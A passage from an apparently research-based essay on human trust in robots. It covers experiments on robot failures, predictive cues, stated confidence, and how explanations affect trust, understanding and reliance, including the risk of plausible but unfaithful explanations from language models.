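| Slip: pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze for 15 seconds, then withdrew | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | +1.31 |

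Violette and colleagues conclude that mistakes do the least damage. The evidence that the failures differ is weak, since the difference narrowly missed their significance threshold after they corrected for multiple tests (q = 0.068). The marker and the freeze are also too close to separate, because the 0.78 points between them is less than the standard error of that difference, about 1.2.

Of the people who saw the thermos video, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. They missed the mistake rather than forgiving it. Others noticed a mistake but still gave the arm credit for its handling. One person who had watched it throw away the stapler wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall."

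These viewers judged performance partly by how fluently the arm moved. Fluent motion is itself a confidence signal, so it is hard to set performance against signals here. At a bench, an arm that smoothly hands over the wrong bracket may do more harm than one that drops the right bracket, because the worker may fit the wrong one without checking it.

The right-hand column gives the performance view more support. Once the arm had succeeded, whether and how it had failed earlier made no significant difference to people's willingness to bet on it, even if it had frozen for 15 seconds. By contrast, the people who gave lower ratings to a pausing arm in Zhou and colleagues' experiments were judging its manner and had no money on the outcome.

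Success also repaired trust without any apology. After two more videos, both showing successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had shown only a failure averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for the rest, so the failure still had a small effect.

That recovery may have gone too far. Someone who started with no idea of the arm's success rate and then saw one failure and two successes should put the chance of another success at (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 60%. That justifies betting on the robot over a coin, but hardly an average score so close to the maximum. People may reasonably have expected a robot to be good at this task from the start, which could justify a higher score. There is no way to check whether their trust was too high, because a person steered the arm to produce each outcome, so the arm had no success rate of its own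 to compare with their trust.

Violette and colleagues doubt that trust would stay high if the robot kept failing. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, point out that a robot can fail repeatedly throughout an interaction, while much of the research covers single failures.

### Trust earned by another robot

If performance alone determined trust, trust in a robot would depend only on that robot's own results. Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer* with two robots that shared a drawing task. NAO, a small humanoid, gave either accurate or inaccurate suggestions, and a Franka robot arm carried out the drawing either reliably or unreliably.

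Accurate advice from NAO increased people's trust in both robots, while inaccurate advice did not change their trust in the arm. The arm's reliability had no significant effect on how closely people followed NAO's suggestions, although that doesn't prove there was no effect. When both robots performed badly, people relied on them less, took longer to decide and were less satisfied.

The arm therefore gained trust from NAO's good advice. This is reasonable if people think the two robots share a camera or a maker, since evidence about one is then partly evidence about the other. But NAO's knowledge of what to draw doesn't show how steadily the arm holds a pen. In a factory where a voice assistant gives excellent assembly advice, workers may come to overestimate how well the arm beside it grips parts.

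## Do people learn how much a robot's signal is worth?

The experiments that best support the sceptics, such as those with Lucas and Nexi, gave people little chance to learn from results. A worker who sees the same arm pause every day also sees what happens next, and may come to take the pauses more seriously or to ignore them. A useless signal should lose its influence with experience if workers adjust like this, but will otherwise keep swaying them.

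Psychologists call this contingency learning: a person learns how much the chance of one event depends on another. A gesture becomes a warning once it has come before failures often enough, provided that failures are rarer without it. A simple measure is:

contingency = P(failure after the signal) − P(failure without the signal)

Contingency is 1 for a perfect warning and 0 for a signal unrelated to failure. The arm that pauses before 20 of its 100 tasks would fail in 15 of those tasks and in 5 of the other 80, so the contingency of its pauses is 0.75 − 0.06, or 0.69.

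### Gestures that predict failure

*Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people learn how a robot's signals relate to its performance. In two experiments, some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance, while for others the gestures predicted nothing.

Suppose two robots each do 49 tasks, fail at 7 and scratch their heads before 7, though not necessarily the same 7. The robots differ only in how often a failure follows the gesture, which is what people would have to learn.

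| Number of tasks | Gesture, then failure | Gesture, then success | No gesture, failure | No gesture, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive gestures | 6 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Unpredictive gestures | 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

With predictive gestures, the robot fails after 86% of its head scratches and in 2% of the other tasks, which gives a contingency of 0.83. With unpredictive gestures, it fails one time in seven whether or not it scratches its head, so the contingency is 0.

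Someone who guessed "success" every time would be right in 42 of the 49 tasks. Treating each head scratch as a warning would raise that to 47 with the predictive gestures but lower it to 37 with the unpredictive ones, so people can guess less accurately if they rely on a gesture that means nothing. In principle, they could quickly learn which kind of robot they were watching. An observer who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should favour the predictive one by 6 to 1 after seeing one head scratch followed by a failure, and by 36 to 1 after seeing two.

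In the experiments by van den Brule and colleagues, people rated a robot whose gestures were predictive as more trustworthy, understandable and reliable than one whose gestures predicted nothing. Both robots gestured, so gesturing alone does not explain the difference.

One possible objection is that a warning does not make a robot fail less often. As with Wang and colleagues' scout robot, we can't tell from the ratings whether people were judging how often the robot succeeded or how useful its warnings were.

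Participants' actions are more informative than their ratings. Those who had learned the relation took preventive action immediately after a predictive gesture, which limited the harm from the robot's mistakes. In the invented example, a person who stepped in after every head scratch would prevent six of the seven failures and intervene needlessly once. With unpredictive gestures, the same habit would prevent one failure and lead to six needless interventions.

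If a robot's way of moving never changes, people have nothing of this kind to learn from it. The same group had earlier compared a robot that moved smoothly with one that trembled, in work that led to *Do Robot Performance and Behavioral Style affect Human Trust?* (2014). *Human-Robot Trust* (2013), a thesis that followed up the result, reports that the trembling made a difference when people watched films of the robot but not when they met it in virtual reality. The thesis tested whether the effect appears in a short task and fades in a longer one. People picked brown balls from a virtual conveyor belt alongside a robot and could correct its mistakes. Trust did not differ significantly in any condition, even in the short task, so it is unclear whether people learn to disregard trembling or never cared about it.

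### Confidence figures that are consistently wrong

Participants in those experiments only had to learn whether a gesture was a warning. A misleading signal is a harder test. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) examined whether people can correct for an AI whose stated confidence is too high, too low or reversed. The study did not involve a robot, and its 200 participants worked online, judging answers on a screen.

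In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent if they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only clue to whether the AI was right. The AI was right half the time, so participants could not do well by always accepting its answers.

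Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI.

| AI's stated confidence | Best rule | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

The reversed version was by far the hardest. At first, people accepted 51% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so its confidence misled them. By the end, they accepted 73% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. With standard confidence, the gap between the two rates grew from 24 to 72 percentage points. The confidence figures therefore influenced people before they helped them much, and about nine minutes of feedback made the figures more helpful.

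The average for the reversed version combines people who learned to use the signal with many who did not. About 44% of the people who saw this version failed to get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other versions. Someone who guessed would get above 60% about 13% of the time, so a few of the apparent learners may have been lucky. By the end, those who failed gave the misleading figures almost no weight on average. This is a partial success, because ignoring a reversed signal is better than following it.

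### How experience changes the meaning of "70%"

Li and Steyvers explained these changes with a model in which each person holds two adjustable beliefs: how far to trust the AI in general, and how much weight to give its confidence.

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a probability of 50% becomes 0. Baseline trust is b, and w is the weight on the AI's stated confidence. After each trial, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the probability they had expected. Both b and w then shift in proportion to the difference, and w shifts more when the stated confidence was far from 50%. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe conditioning.

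People started with an average baseline trust, b, of 0.60 and an average weight, w, of 0.69. When the AI reports 70% confidence, which is 0.85 in log-odds, a person with these averages would expect it to be right with log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 1.19, or a probability of 77%. If the AI is wrong, the error is −0.77. For people who saw the overconfident version, the estimated learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so baseline trust falls to 0.25 and the weight only to 0.66. The next time the AI reports 70%, the person expects it to be right with a probability of 69%.

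After 50 trials with the overconfident version, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. Those averages imply that people now expected the AI to be right only when its confidence was above about 66%, up from about 30% at the start. The best cut-off was 75%, so they had corrected most of the bias.

A worker's trust in an arm can improve in two ways, one for each belief. A lower b makes the worker warier before every task. Only a higher w helps the worker choose which tasks to take over, and Ana lacked that.

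These participants had an unusually good signal to learn from. Someone who used it perfectly could have classified 97% of the answers correctly. It would score above 0.99 on the scale where 0.5 is chance, while the confidence of Godwin's retrained robot model scored 0.73. The model's original confidence scored 0.45, which means it tended to be slightly higher when the model was wrong, but a worker would need far more than 50 tasks to discover that.

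In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 29% of participants recognised an underconfident AI as underconfident, and 26% recognised an overconfident one as overconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was appropriate. People with the overconfident AI also misused its advice at a higher rate (41%) than people with a well-calibrated AI (28%).

Both findings can be true. Li and Steyvers had people do nothing but work out when the AI was right, told them the answer every time, and never asked them to describe the bias. People may learn to compensate for a bias they could not put into words. They may also need to give the task their full attention to learn at all, and a worker fitting brackets can't give a robot's display that much attention.

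### When a reliable cue starts to mislead

The confidence figures in Li and Steyvers' experiment kept the same meaning throughout, but a cue on a robot's display can work well for months and then go wrong. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) tested how people respond when this happens, using Sawyer, an industrial arm with a built-in screen.

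A robot arm reached for one of six coloured squares, and participants had to select the same square on a tablet as early as they could. Any time they saved went to a memory task. One group saw on-screen eyes that looked towards the target from a second before the arm moved, another saw arrows, and a third saw a blank screen. The eyes and arrows signalled the arm's destination rather than the robot's confidence, but people still had to decide how far to rely on them. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 42 people each time.

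The cues were right in the first 18 trials, pointed to the wrong square in the next two, and were right in the last 18. Just before the errors, people who saw the eyes identified the target sooner than people without cues, by 0.9 seconds in the first study and 0.7 seconds in the second. In the six trials after the errors, that advantage mostly disappeared, although the eyes were right every time.

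The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 5, with the first study's figure before the second's.

| Cue on the screen | After 12 correct trials | After the block with two errors | After 12 more correct trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.75 / 3.82 | 2.36 / 2.54 | 3.39 / 3.36 |
| Arrows | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3.18 / 3.14 | 3.93 / 3.93 |
| None | 3.75 / 3.64 | 3.89 / 3.79 | 3.96 / 3.64 |

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked. After the errors in the first study, people looked at the screen less often and at the arm more often, but this change did not differ clearly between the groups with and without cues. In the second study, only the people shown the eyes looked at the arm more often, and they did not look at the screen significantly less often. They seem to have kept using the cue but waited for the arm's movement to confirm it.

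Trust fell further than the cue's record justified. When trust was lowest, the eyes had been right in 24 of 26 trials, and ratings had dropped by 1.4 points in one study and 1.3 in the other. But two errors in a row may mean that the display has broken, and six correct trials are not enough to rule that out, so a person who suspects a fault is right to watch the arm for a while.

Trust then recovered, and Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch describe it as fully restored in the second study because the final ratings did not differ significantly from those before the errors. With 14 people in each group, a lasting loss would have been easy to miss. Trust in the robot with eyes ended 0.36 points lower in the first study and 0.46 points lower in the second. The speed advantage of the eyes also only partly returned.

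People can't learn what a cue is worth if they pay no attention to it. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which participants were not told what the cues meant. They seldom used the cues, many missed the errors, and the cues had no significant effect on trust or on predictions. For the 2026 studies, the researchers explained and demonstrated the cues, and 47 of the 56 people who saw cues noticed the errors. The researchers had also made the directions easier to read, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a factory that installs a new signal would be wise to explain it to workers.

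### Why learning is harder at a workbench

Li and Steyvers' participants saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. A worker whose robot arm fails once in 100 tasks would see that many failures in about 2,500 tasks, which would take five weeks at 500 tasks a week. By then the worker may have forgotten which failures followed a pause.

Workers who act on a signal also lose the chance to test it. Someone who fetches the bracket by hand at every pause never finds out whether the arm would have dropped it, so a false belief that pauses are warnings can last indefinitely. A worker who wrongly believes that pauses are harmless will learn otherwise, because they let the arm carry on and see it fail.

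This matters most when the robot changes. Suppose a software update slows the path planner of the arm from the earlier example, so that its pauses are no longer related to failure. A worker who still takes over at every pause goes from 10 errors per 100 tasks to about 32. The worker will see the failures that come without warning, which rise from 5 to about 16. Needless takeovers rise by the same amount, but they will look just like useful ones to the worker.

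People may also keep old habits despite new evidence. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which concerns people who work with AI rather than robots, lists several possible reasons why people stop revising their opinion of a system. Early feedback may anchor later judgements, expectations may settle, or each new outcome may be too weak to change their answer. People may also change what they say about the system but rely on it as before. Retraining workers after a robot is updated would help those who haven't revised their opinion, but those who already know that the pauses have changed may need a clearer rule for how to respond.

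Robots that fail in many different ways may also be harder to learn about. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people do a physical task with a robot that failed repeatedly, and found that trust fell less when the failures were all of one type than when they varied. People may have learned what to expect from a robot that kept failing in the same way, or they may have been less annoyed by it.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

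A decisive experiment would have people work beside a real robot arm for several days and several hundred tasks, with pay that depends on speed and the number of faulty parts. The arm would fail at 20% of its tasks. In one group, 15 of every 20 pauses would come before a failure. In another, 4 of every 20 would, as expected by chance. A third group's arm would never pause. On randomly chosen tasks, workers would have to let the arm finish, so that they kept seeing what follows a pause. Halfway through, the researchers would swap the first two groups' arms without telling the workers.

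If people learn what signals are worth, the first group should take over after pauses more and more reliably, and the second group should gradually stop reacting to them. After the swap, each group should shift towards the other's behaviour. If signals sway people whether or not they are informative, both groups will take over about equally often after a pause, and the group with meaningless pauses will still do so on the last day.

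The result could well fall in between. A missed failure can be far worse than a needless takeover, so people might learn to heed a useful pause within a day but take weeks to learn to ignore a useless one. Repeating the experiment with an arm that fails at 1% of its tasks would show whether people learn at all when failures are as rare as a factory would want.

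## Do a robot's explanations improve judgement or only raise trust?

A worker may need hundreds of tasks to learn what a robot arm's pauses mean, but can understand "this part is too heavy for me" the first time the arm says it. Such an explanation may raise the worker's trust. It may also improve understanding, which helps the worker predict what the arm will do or work out why it failed, or improve reliance, which means the worker accepts the arm's good work and catches its errors. One effect can occur without the others. For example, a worker who hears a sensible reason for a wrong choice may trust the arm more but catch fewer of its errors.

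### A robot that opened medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, measured trust and understanding in the same people. Their robot learned to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 human demonstrations recorded with a glove that sensed force. A planner stored the order of the steps, such as push, twist and pull, while a touch model chose the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot could use either one alone or combine them.

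The experiment had 150 participants in five groups of 30. Everyone watched two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to. Three groups also saw a live display, which showed the first group the planner's steps, the second the gripper's forces and the third both. After each video, the fourth group read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed. The fifth group got no explanation. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted each action from eight options, so random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

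| Explanation | Average trust (0 to 100) | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Live display of forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Live display of the plan | 81.9 | 64% |
| Live display of both | 82.6 | 64% |

Both displays that included the plan significantly improved trust and prediction compared with no explanation. The display of forces alone had no significant effect on either. The text summary improved prediction but not trust.

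That last result shows that people can understand a robot better without trusting it more. It also undermines the assumption Edmonds and colleagues made when they used accurate prediction as a second measure of trust. They conclude that text is a poor way to gain trust. But the text summary came after the video, while the displays ran during it, so the timing may have mattered more than the format.

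The experiment did not test whether the higher trust ratings were more accurate. All five groups saw the robot succeed once and fail once, so its record was no reason to rate it at 83 instead of 72, though a visible, sensible plan may be some evidence of ability. Participants also predicted only the robot's next action, and someone can know that the robot will twist the cap next without knowing whether the cap will come off.

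The explanation that earned the most trust came from the best-performing system, the combined model, which opened significantly more bottles than either model alone. But the plan alone earned almost as much trust, and adding the forces raised the rating by only 0.7 points. The forces mattered much more for opening bottles than for trust. Over 31 attempts at each of five bottles, the planner and the touch model did not differ significantly when used alone, and the touch model did better on a cap that had to be pinched at particular points. A person who watched only the plan would see the right steps in the right order even if the gripper was squeezing the wrong part of the cap.

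### Explanations that help people fix a fault

When a robot has already stopped, the person beside it needs to know what to do. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed 70 people a simulated robot that failed to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. For each failure, people identified the cause and suggested a solution. They did this six times without explanations, then 12 times with the type of explanation assigned to their group, except for one group that never received any.

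The simplest explanation gave only the failed action, for example that the robot could not find the object. Others added the cause (such as the object being hidden from view), the last step the robot had completed, or both. People who heard the cause improved more at diagnosing failures than people who heard only the failed action or nothing, and more at finding solutions than people who heard nothing. Explanations with both the cause and the last completed step worked best overall, especially for faults in the robot's hardware or software, which people could not see.

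This improvement is not surprising, because an explanation that names the cause contains much of the answer. The improvement also depended on the explanations being true, as all of them were in this experiment. Das and colleagues did not measure trust, and participants did not have to decide whether to rely on a robot that was still working.

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had 55 people work with a real robot to fill a shelf over four rounds. The robot needed help with nine of the 16 objects. In one kind of failure, it could not reach the part of the shelf where the object belonged. The shortest explanation was "I can't place the object", followed by "Place it for me". The fullest gave the reason and asked the person to put the object in the place the robot couldn't reach.

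In the first round, 18% of people who heard the shortest explanation resolved this failure, compared with 61% of those who heard the fullest. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people who did not resolve it may have put the object on the upper shelf because they did not realise it belonged on the lower one. The fullest explanation also contained a more precise request, so it may have helped by giving people a clearer instruction rather than a better understanding of the robot.

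More detail did not always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, 82% of people resolved the failure after the shortest explanation and 97% after the fullest, but only 55% after one of medium length. When the solution was easy to see, as when the robot failed to pick something up, people nearly always succeeded whichever explanation it gave.

People did not improve with practice when the explanation was poor. Of the 11 people who heard the shortest explanation in every round, only two put the out-of-reach object in the right place in the first round, and only two did so in each of the last two. They apparently received too little information to discover their mistake.

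Yet satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups, which were small enough to hide a real difference. The questionnaire measured how well people felt they understood, and people who don't know they put a box on the wrong shelf have no reason to be dissatisfied. A manufacturer that chose explanations by customer ratings could end up with one that fails four times out of five.

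### How little an explanation needs to contain to raise trust

Tabatabaei and colleagues, whose robot failed repeatedly while assembling puzzles with people, also varied how it reacted to its failures. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix whatever needed fixing. At other times it named the specific cause and apologised, and for two of the three types of failure it also corrected the problem.

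When the robot failed to grip a piece or put one in the wrong place, people trusted it more after either the vague or the specific message than after silence. The two messages' effects on trust did not differ significantly, even though the specific one came with a repair. When the robot froze for 15 seconds, neither message had a significant effect, perhaps because the robot had already resumed work.

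Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because a robot that detects its failures is more useful than one that moves an empty gripper to the puzzle and carries on. But the vague message raised trust without explaining what caused the failure. The content of an explanation may matter more in other settings, since Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite work by LeMasurier in which specific explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements.

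The timing of an explanation also affects trust. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared a system that explained failures after they happened with one that predicted problems and explained them in advance. People trusted the predictive system more and thought it more intelligent. That extra trust is deserved only if the predictions are usually right. An early explanation can also help a worker prevent a failure. If an arm announces that a shelf is out of reach before it sets off, a worker can take the part, whereas by the time of a later explanation the arm may already have dropped it.

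*REX* (2024) reports an online study in which trust and satisfaction were higher when a robot worked around a problem and explained what it had done. The explanation helped people see the robot's behaviour as deliberate rather than as a malfunction. This helps if the behaviour was deliberate, but a plausible explanation could also make a real malfunction look deliberate.

Studies that combine an explanation with other attempts to win back trust cannot show what the explanation contributed. *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026) describes a building task in which a robot made a mistake, then apologised, gave an explanation and promised to improve. Trust in the robot returned to its original level, but every participant heard all three statements, so the apology or the promise may account for most of the recovery.

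### The same explanation for a good route and a bad one

In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested an explanation that turned out to be right for some participants and wrong for others. The 82 participants followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to collect supplies from a helicopter. After a training run across a bridge, the robot unexpectedly left the planned route. It did so silently for half the participants, but told the others, who also heard regular progress updates, that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. Nobody could see the river at that point.

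Half of each group then learned that the riverbed was dry and the team had arrived two minutes early. The rest learned that the riverbed was not fully dry, quicksand had made it impossible to cross, and the mission had failed.

Just after the robot left the route, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale than people who had not. After the outcome, the gap was 0.8 points. The outcome itself made a difference of 1.6 points, twice as much, which supports the view that performance affects trust more than signals do. The explanation did not significantly soften the effect of failure.

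Kox and colleagues conclude that explanations can stop people from losing trust unjustly when a robot does something unexpected. This conclusion fits the people whose shortcut worked. For the others, the explanation was wrong on the point that mattered, and it kept their trust high while the robot led them towards quicksand. Even after the mission failed, there was no sign that people held the false explanation against the robot. The robot used the same words in both cases, so its explanation could not have helped anyone tell a good detour from a bad one.

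The experiment measured trust, not reliance, because participants had to stay close to the robot whatever they thought of it. Only the explaining robot had a voice, but the voice alone is unlikely to account for the result, since routine updates made no significant difference to trust during the training run.

An explanation's effect on trust may also fade. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, had people supervise a robot while doing another task. The explanation made a difference at first, but after several trials people who had received one trusted the robot no more than people who had not.

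Sorting the main experiments by what they measured shows where the evidence is thin.

| Effect measured | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Edmonds and colleagues | Higher with a live plan, but not with text |
| Trust | Tabatabaei and colleagues | Higher after two types of failure, with a vague or a specific message |
| Trust | LeMasurier and colleagues | Higher when the explanation came before the failure |
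| Trust | Kox and colleagues | Higher whether the explanation was right or wrong |
| Understanding | Edmonds and colleagues | Better predictions with a live plan or text |
| Understanding | Das and colleagues | Better diagnoses and solutions when people learned the cause |
| Understanding | Khanna and colleagues | More successful fixes for some failures |
| Reliance | Wang and colleagues' scout robot | More correct decisions with a faulty robot |

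Even vague or wrong explanations could raise trust, but people's understanding depended on what the explanation contained. Only the scout experiment tested whether people could use an explanation to reject a robot's mistakes.

### Fluent explanations that don't match the cause

The scout's explanations came straight from its sensor readings, so they were faithful to what had produced its verdict. A language model can write a more natural explanation of almost anything a robot does, but that explanation isn't guaranteed to match the real cause.

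Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that such explanations can be convincing and still mislead, because the model invents facts or because its account does not reflect the robot's internal reasoning. This is a position paper and does not measure the risk. Scheltinga, in *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, reports that language models can give useful explanations of failures from a robot's logs, but do not do so consistently.

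Das and colleagues measured how often a smaller system of this kind gets the cause wrong. They trained a neural network on failures in a simulated kitchen to write explanations word by word, then tested it in a simulated office, where on average 82% of its explanations were correct. It had trouble distinguishing an object that was too far away from one that was too close to other objects. Given the wrong explanation, a person might push the object closer to the robot instead of clearing space around it.

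In a test with 41 new participants, explanations from the best version of the network helped people diagnose failures about as well as handwritten ones did. People given the network's explanations were also better at finding solutions than people given none, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). The results are encouraging for automatic explanations, but they do not show what people did when an explanation was wrong.

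A robot's explanations have a different error rate from the robot itself. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a robot that classifies objects well and reports its accuracy correctly, but explains poorly what influenced each classification. They argue that people need to know how reliable both the robot and its explanations are.

A fluent explanation could be worse than none. Suppose a robot arm hands a worker 100 brackets for a panel that needs brackets with three holes. In 20 cases, the arm's camera miscounts the holes and the arm picks a bracket with two. Without an explanation, the worker inspects each bracket briefly and catches 10 of the 20 wrong ones.

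Now suppose a language model writes a reason for each choice after looking only at the chosen bracket. When the arm picks a two-hole bracket, the model writes that the bracket's size and shape suit the panel. That explanation sounds sensible but isn't why the arm chose the bracket. If the explanation reassures the worker enough to stop inspecting, all 20 wrong brackets get through.

A faithful report would be "I counted three holes." The worker can see only two, so the mistake is obvious. Suppose the worker catches 16 of the 20 wrong brackets by checking these reports, but also misreads two right brackets and rejects them.

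| Explanation | Wrong brackets accepted | Right brackets rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the worker inspects briefly | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A plausible reason, and the worker stops inspecting | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A faithful report, and the worker checks it | 4 | 2 | 6 |

People might give the same trust rating to a merely plausible explanation and a faithful one. Only the faithful explanation would have changed if the robot's camera had detected something else. An engineer can test this by covering one of the holes in the camera's view and seeing whether the explanation changes.

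### When people can check an explanation

Defenders of explanations can reply that this is a reason for robots to give faithful explanations rather than none. Their best evidence is the scout experiment, in which hearing the sensor readings helped people make better decisions with the faulty robot. Das and Khanna's work also shows that specific information can help people act correctly. A vague "something went wrong" gives people less to compare with what they can see.

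But even a faithful explanation helps people catch errors only if they have something to check it against. The scout's teammates could compare one sensor with another, and a worker can count the holes in a bracket. Kox's participants could not see the river, so they could not check the explanation. A worker who is told that an arm's grip force is normal has the same problem. Showing a sensor reading or a camera image beside such an explanation would help, if the worker has time to look.

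People may also notice when parts of an explanation do not fit together. Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of robot failures. The explanations used several channels of communication and were sometimes incoherent. The researchers expected people to judge an explanation as incomplete if its parts were disconnected and as incorrect if they contradicted each other. The exploratory experiment's initial findings suggest only that incoherence may have an effect. A contradiction would usefully warn people that something in the explanation is wrong, but a fluent language model could remove that warning by making every channel give the same wrong account.

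The way a robot delivers an explanation can also affect whether people accept it. The students who talked with Lucas accepted the same explanations more often when the robot seemed unsure, so they were not judging the content alone. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024), 24 people who watched a robot in person considered speech more humanlike than non-verbal and visual cues. That may be a reason to prefer speech for comfort, but it is not evidence that speech makes people better at spotting a false explanation.

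### True and false explanations of right and wrong actions

Kox's experiment could not separate the effects of a true explanation and a good outcome, because the explanation was true when the route worked and false when it failed. A better experiment would vary the explanation's truth and the route's outcome independently, and let people reject what the robot did.

The bracket task would suit this. The arm would choose by counting holes and would sometimes miscount. It would explain its choice with either the real reason or a plausible one it had not used.

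| | Right bracket (three holes) | Wrong bracket (two holes) |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation | "I counted three holes," and the count is correct | "I counted three holes," but the camera miscounted |
| False explanation | "I matched the colour," though the arm ignored colour | "I matched the colour," though the arm ignored colour |

All the brackets would be the right colour, so the false explanation would never look wrong. Because a hole count may be easier to check than a colour, other participants would work with an arm that really chose by colour and sometimes misjudged it. For them, the explanation about colour would be true and the one about holes false. Another group would hear no explanation.

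Workers would accept or reject each bracket and lose pay for every mistake. They would also rate their trust and predict which bracket the arm would take from a new tray. The experiment would then measure trust, understanding and reliance in the same people.

If explanations only raise trust, workers who hear any explanation will accept more brackets, both right and wrong, than workers who hear none. If true explanations improve judgement, workers who hear them will accept fewer wrong brackets than workers who hear no explanation, and about as many right ones. If workers who heard false explanations accepted more wrong brackets than workers who heard nothing, that would confirm the central worry about language models.

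False explanations of right choices would make a worker worse at predicting when the arm will fail. The harm would not be obvious at first, because the worker would accept the bracket and be correct. But a worker who wrongly believes that the arm matches colours has no reason to expect trouble when grease fills one of the bracket's holes.

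## Can current measures tell calibrated trust from high trust?

Much of the evidence on robots' signals consists of questionnaire ratings of trust and counts of how often people followed the robot's recommendations. Neither measure can distinguish a worker whose trust in a robot arm is accurate from one whose trust is just high. Researchers often have the data to tell the two apart but leave it out of their articles, though in one case readers can recover it from the published averages.

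### What the questionnaires ask

The best-known trust questionnaire covers machines in general. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and a journal version followed in 2000. They collected words that people connect with trust, grouped them by similarity and wrote 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". People rate each one from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

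Developing the questionnaire did not involve an actual machine. Lewis and colleagues therefore think it measures a person's general readiness to trust automation more than trust in a specific system. They cite a study in which changes in reliability altered people's ratings on other questionnaires but not on this one. The HRI Scale Database, which reviews questionnaires about robots, adds that nobody reported how the words were turned into statements.

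Schaefer's 2016 Trust Perception Scale-HRI is specifically about robots. HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists its 40 items, for which respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, "function successfully", "have errors" or be "a good teammate". Because the answers are percentages, the scale comes closer to measuring calibration than the other questionnaires. If a worker answers 90% to "function successfully" and the arm succeeds 80% of the time, the worker has overestimated it by 10 points. But the overall score combines that answer with others about whether the robot is "pleasant", "lifelike" and able to "know the difference between friend and foe".

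The short version of Schaefer's scale is a poor choice for studying signals. Schaefer's article identifies 11 of its 14 items, and three of those are about whether the robot will "provide feedback", "provide appropriate information" and "communicate with people". Suppose an arm starts to state its confidence, and a worker raises only those three answers, from 40% to 80%. The worker's trust score, averaged over the 11 items, rises by about 11 points, even though the worker expects the arm to drop as many brackets as before.

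A questionnaire by Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb, also from 2016, suits an assembly bench better. They first asked people for their views on industrial robots, then wrote items about the robot's performance and physical attributes. The questionnaire has 10 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), according to University of Bologna's *Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration questionnaire*. It passes 11 of 13 checks in HRI Scale Database's *A Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), more than any other trust questionnaire there. One of the two it fails is a test of validity, which would show whether the scores relate to anything outside the questionnaire.

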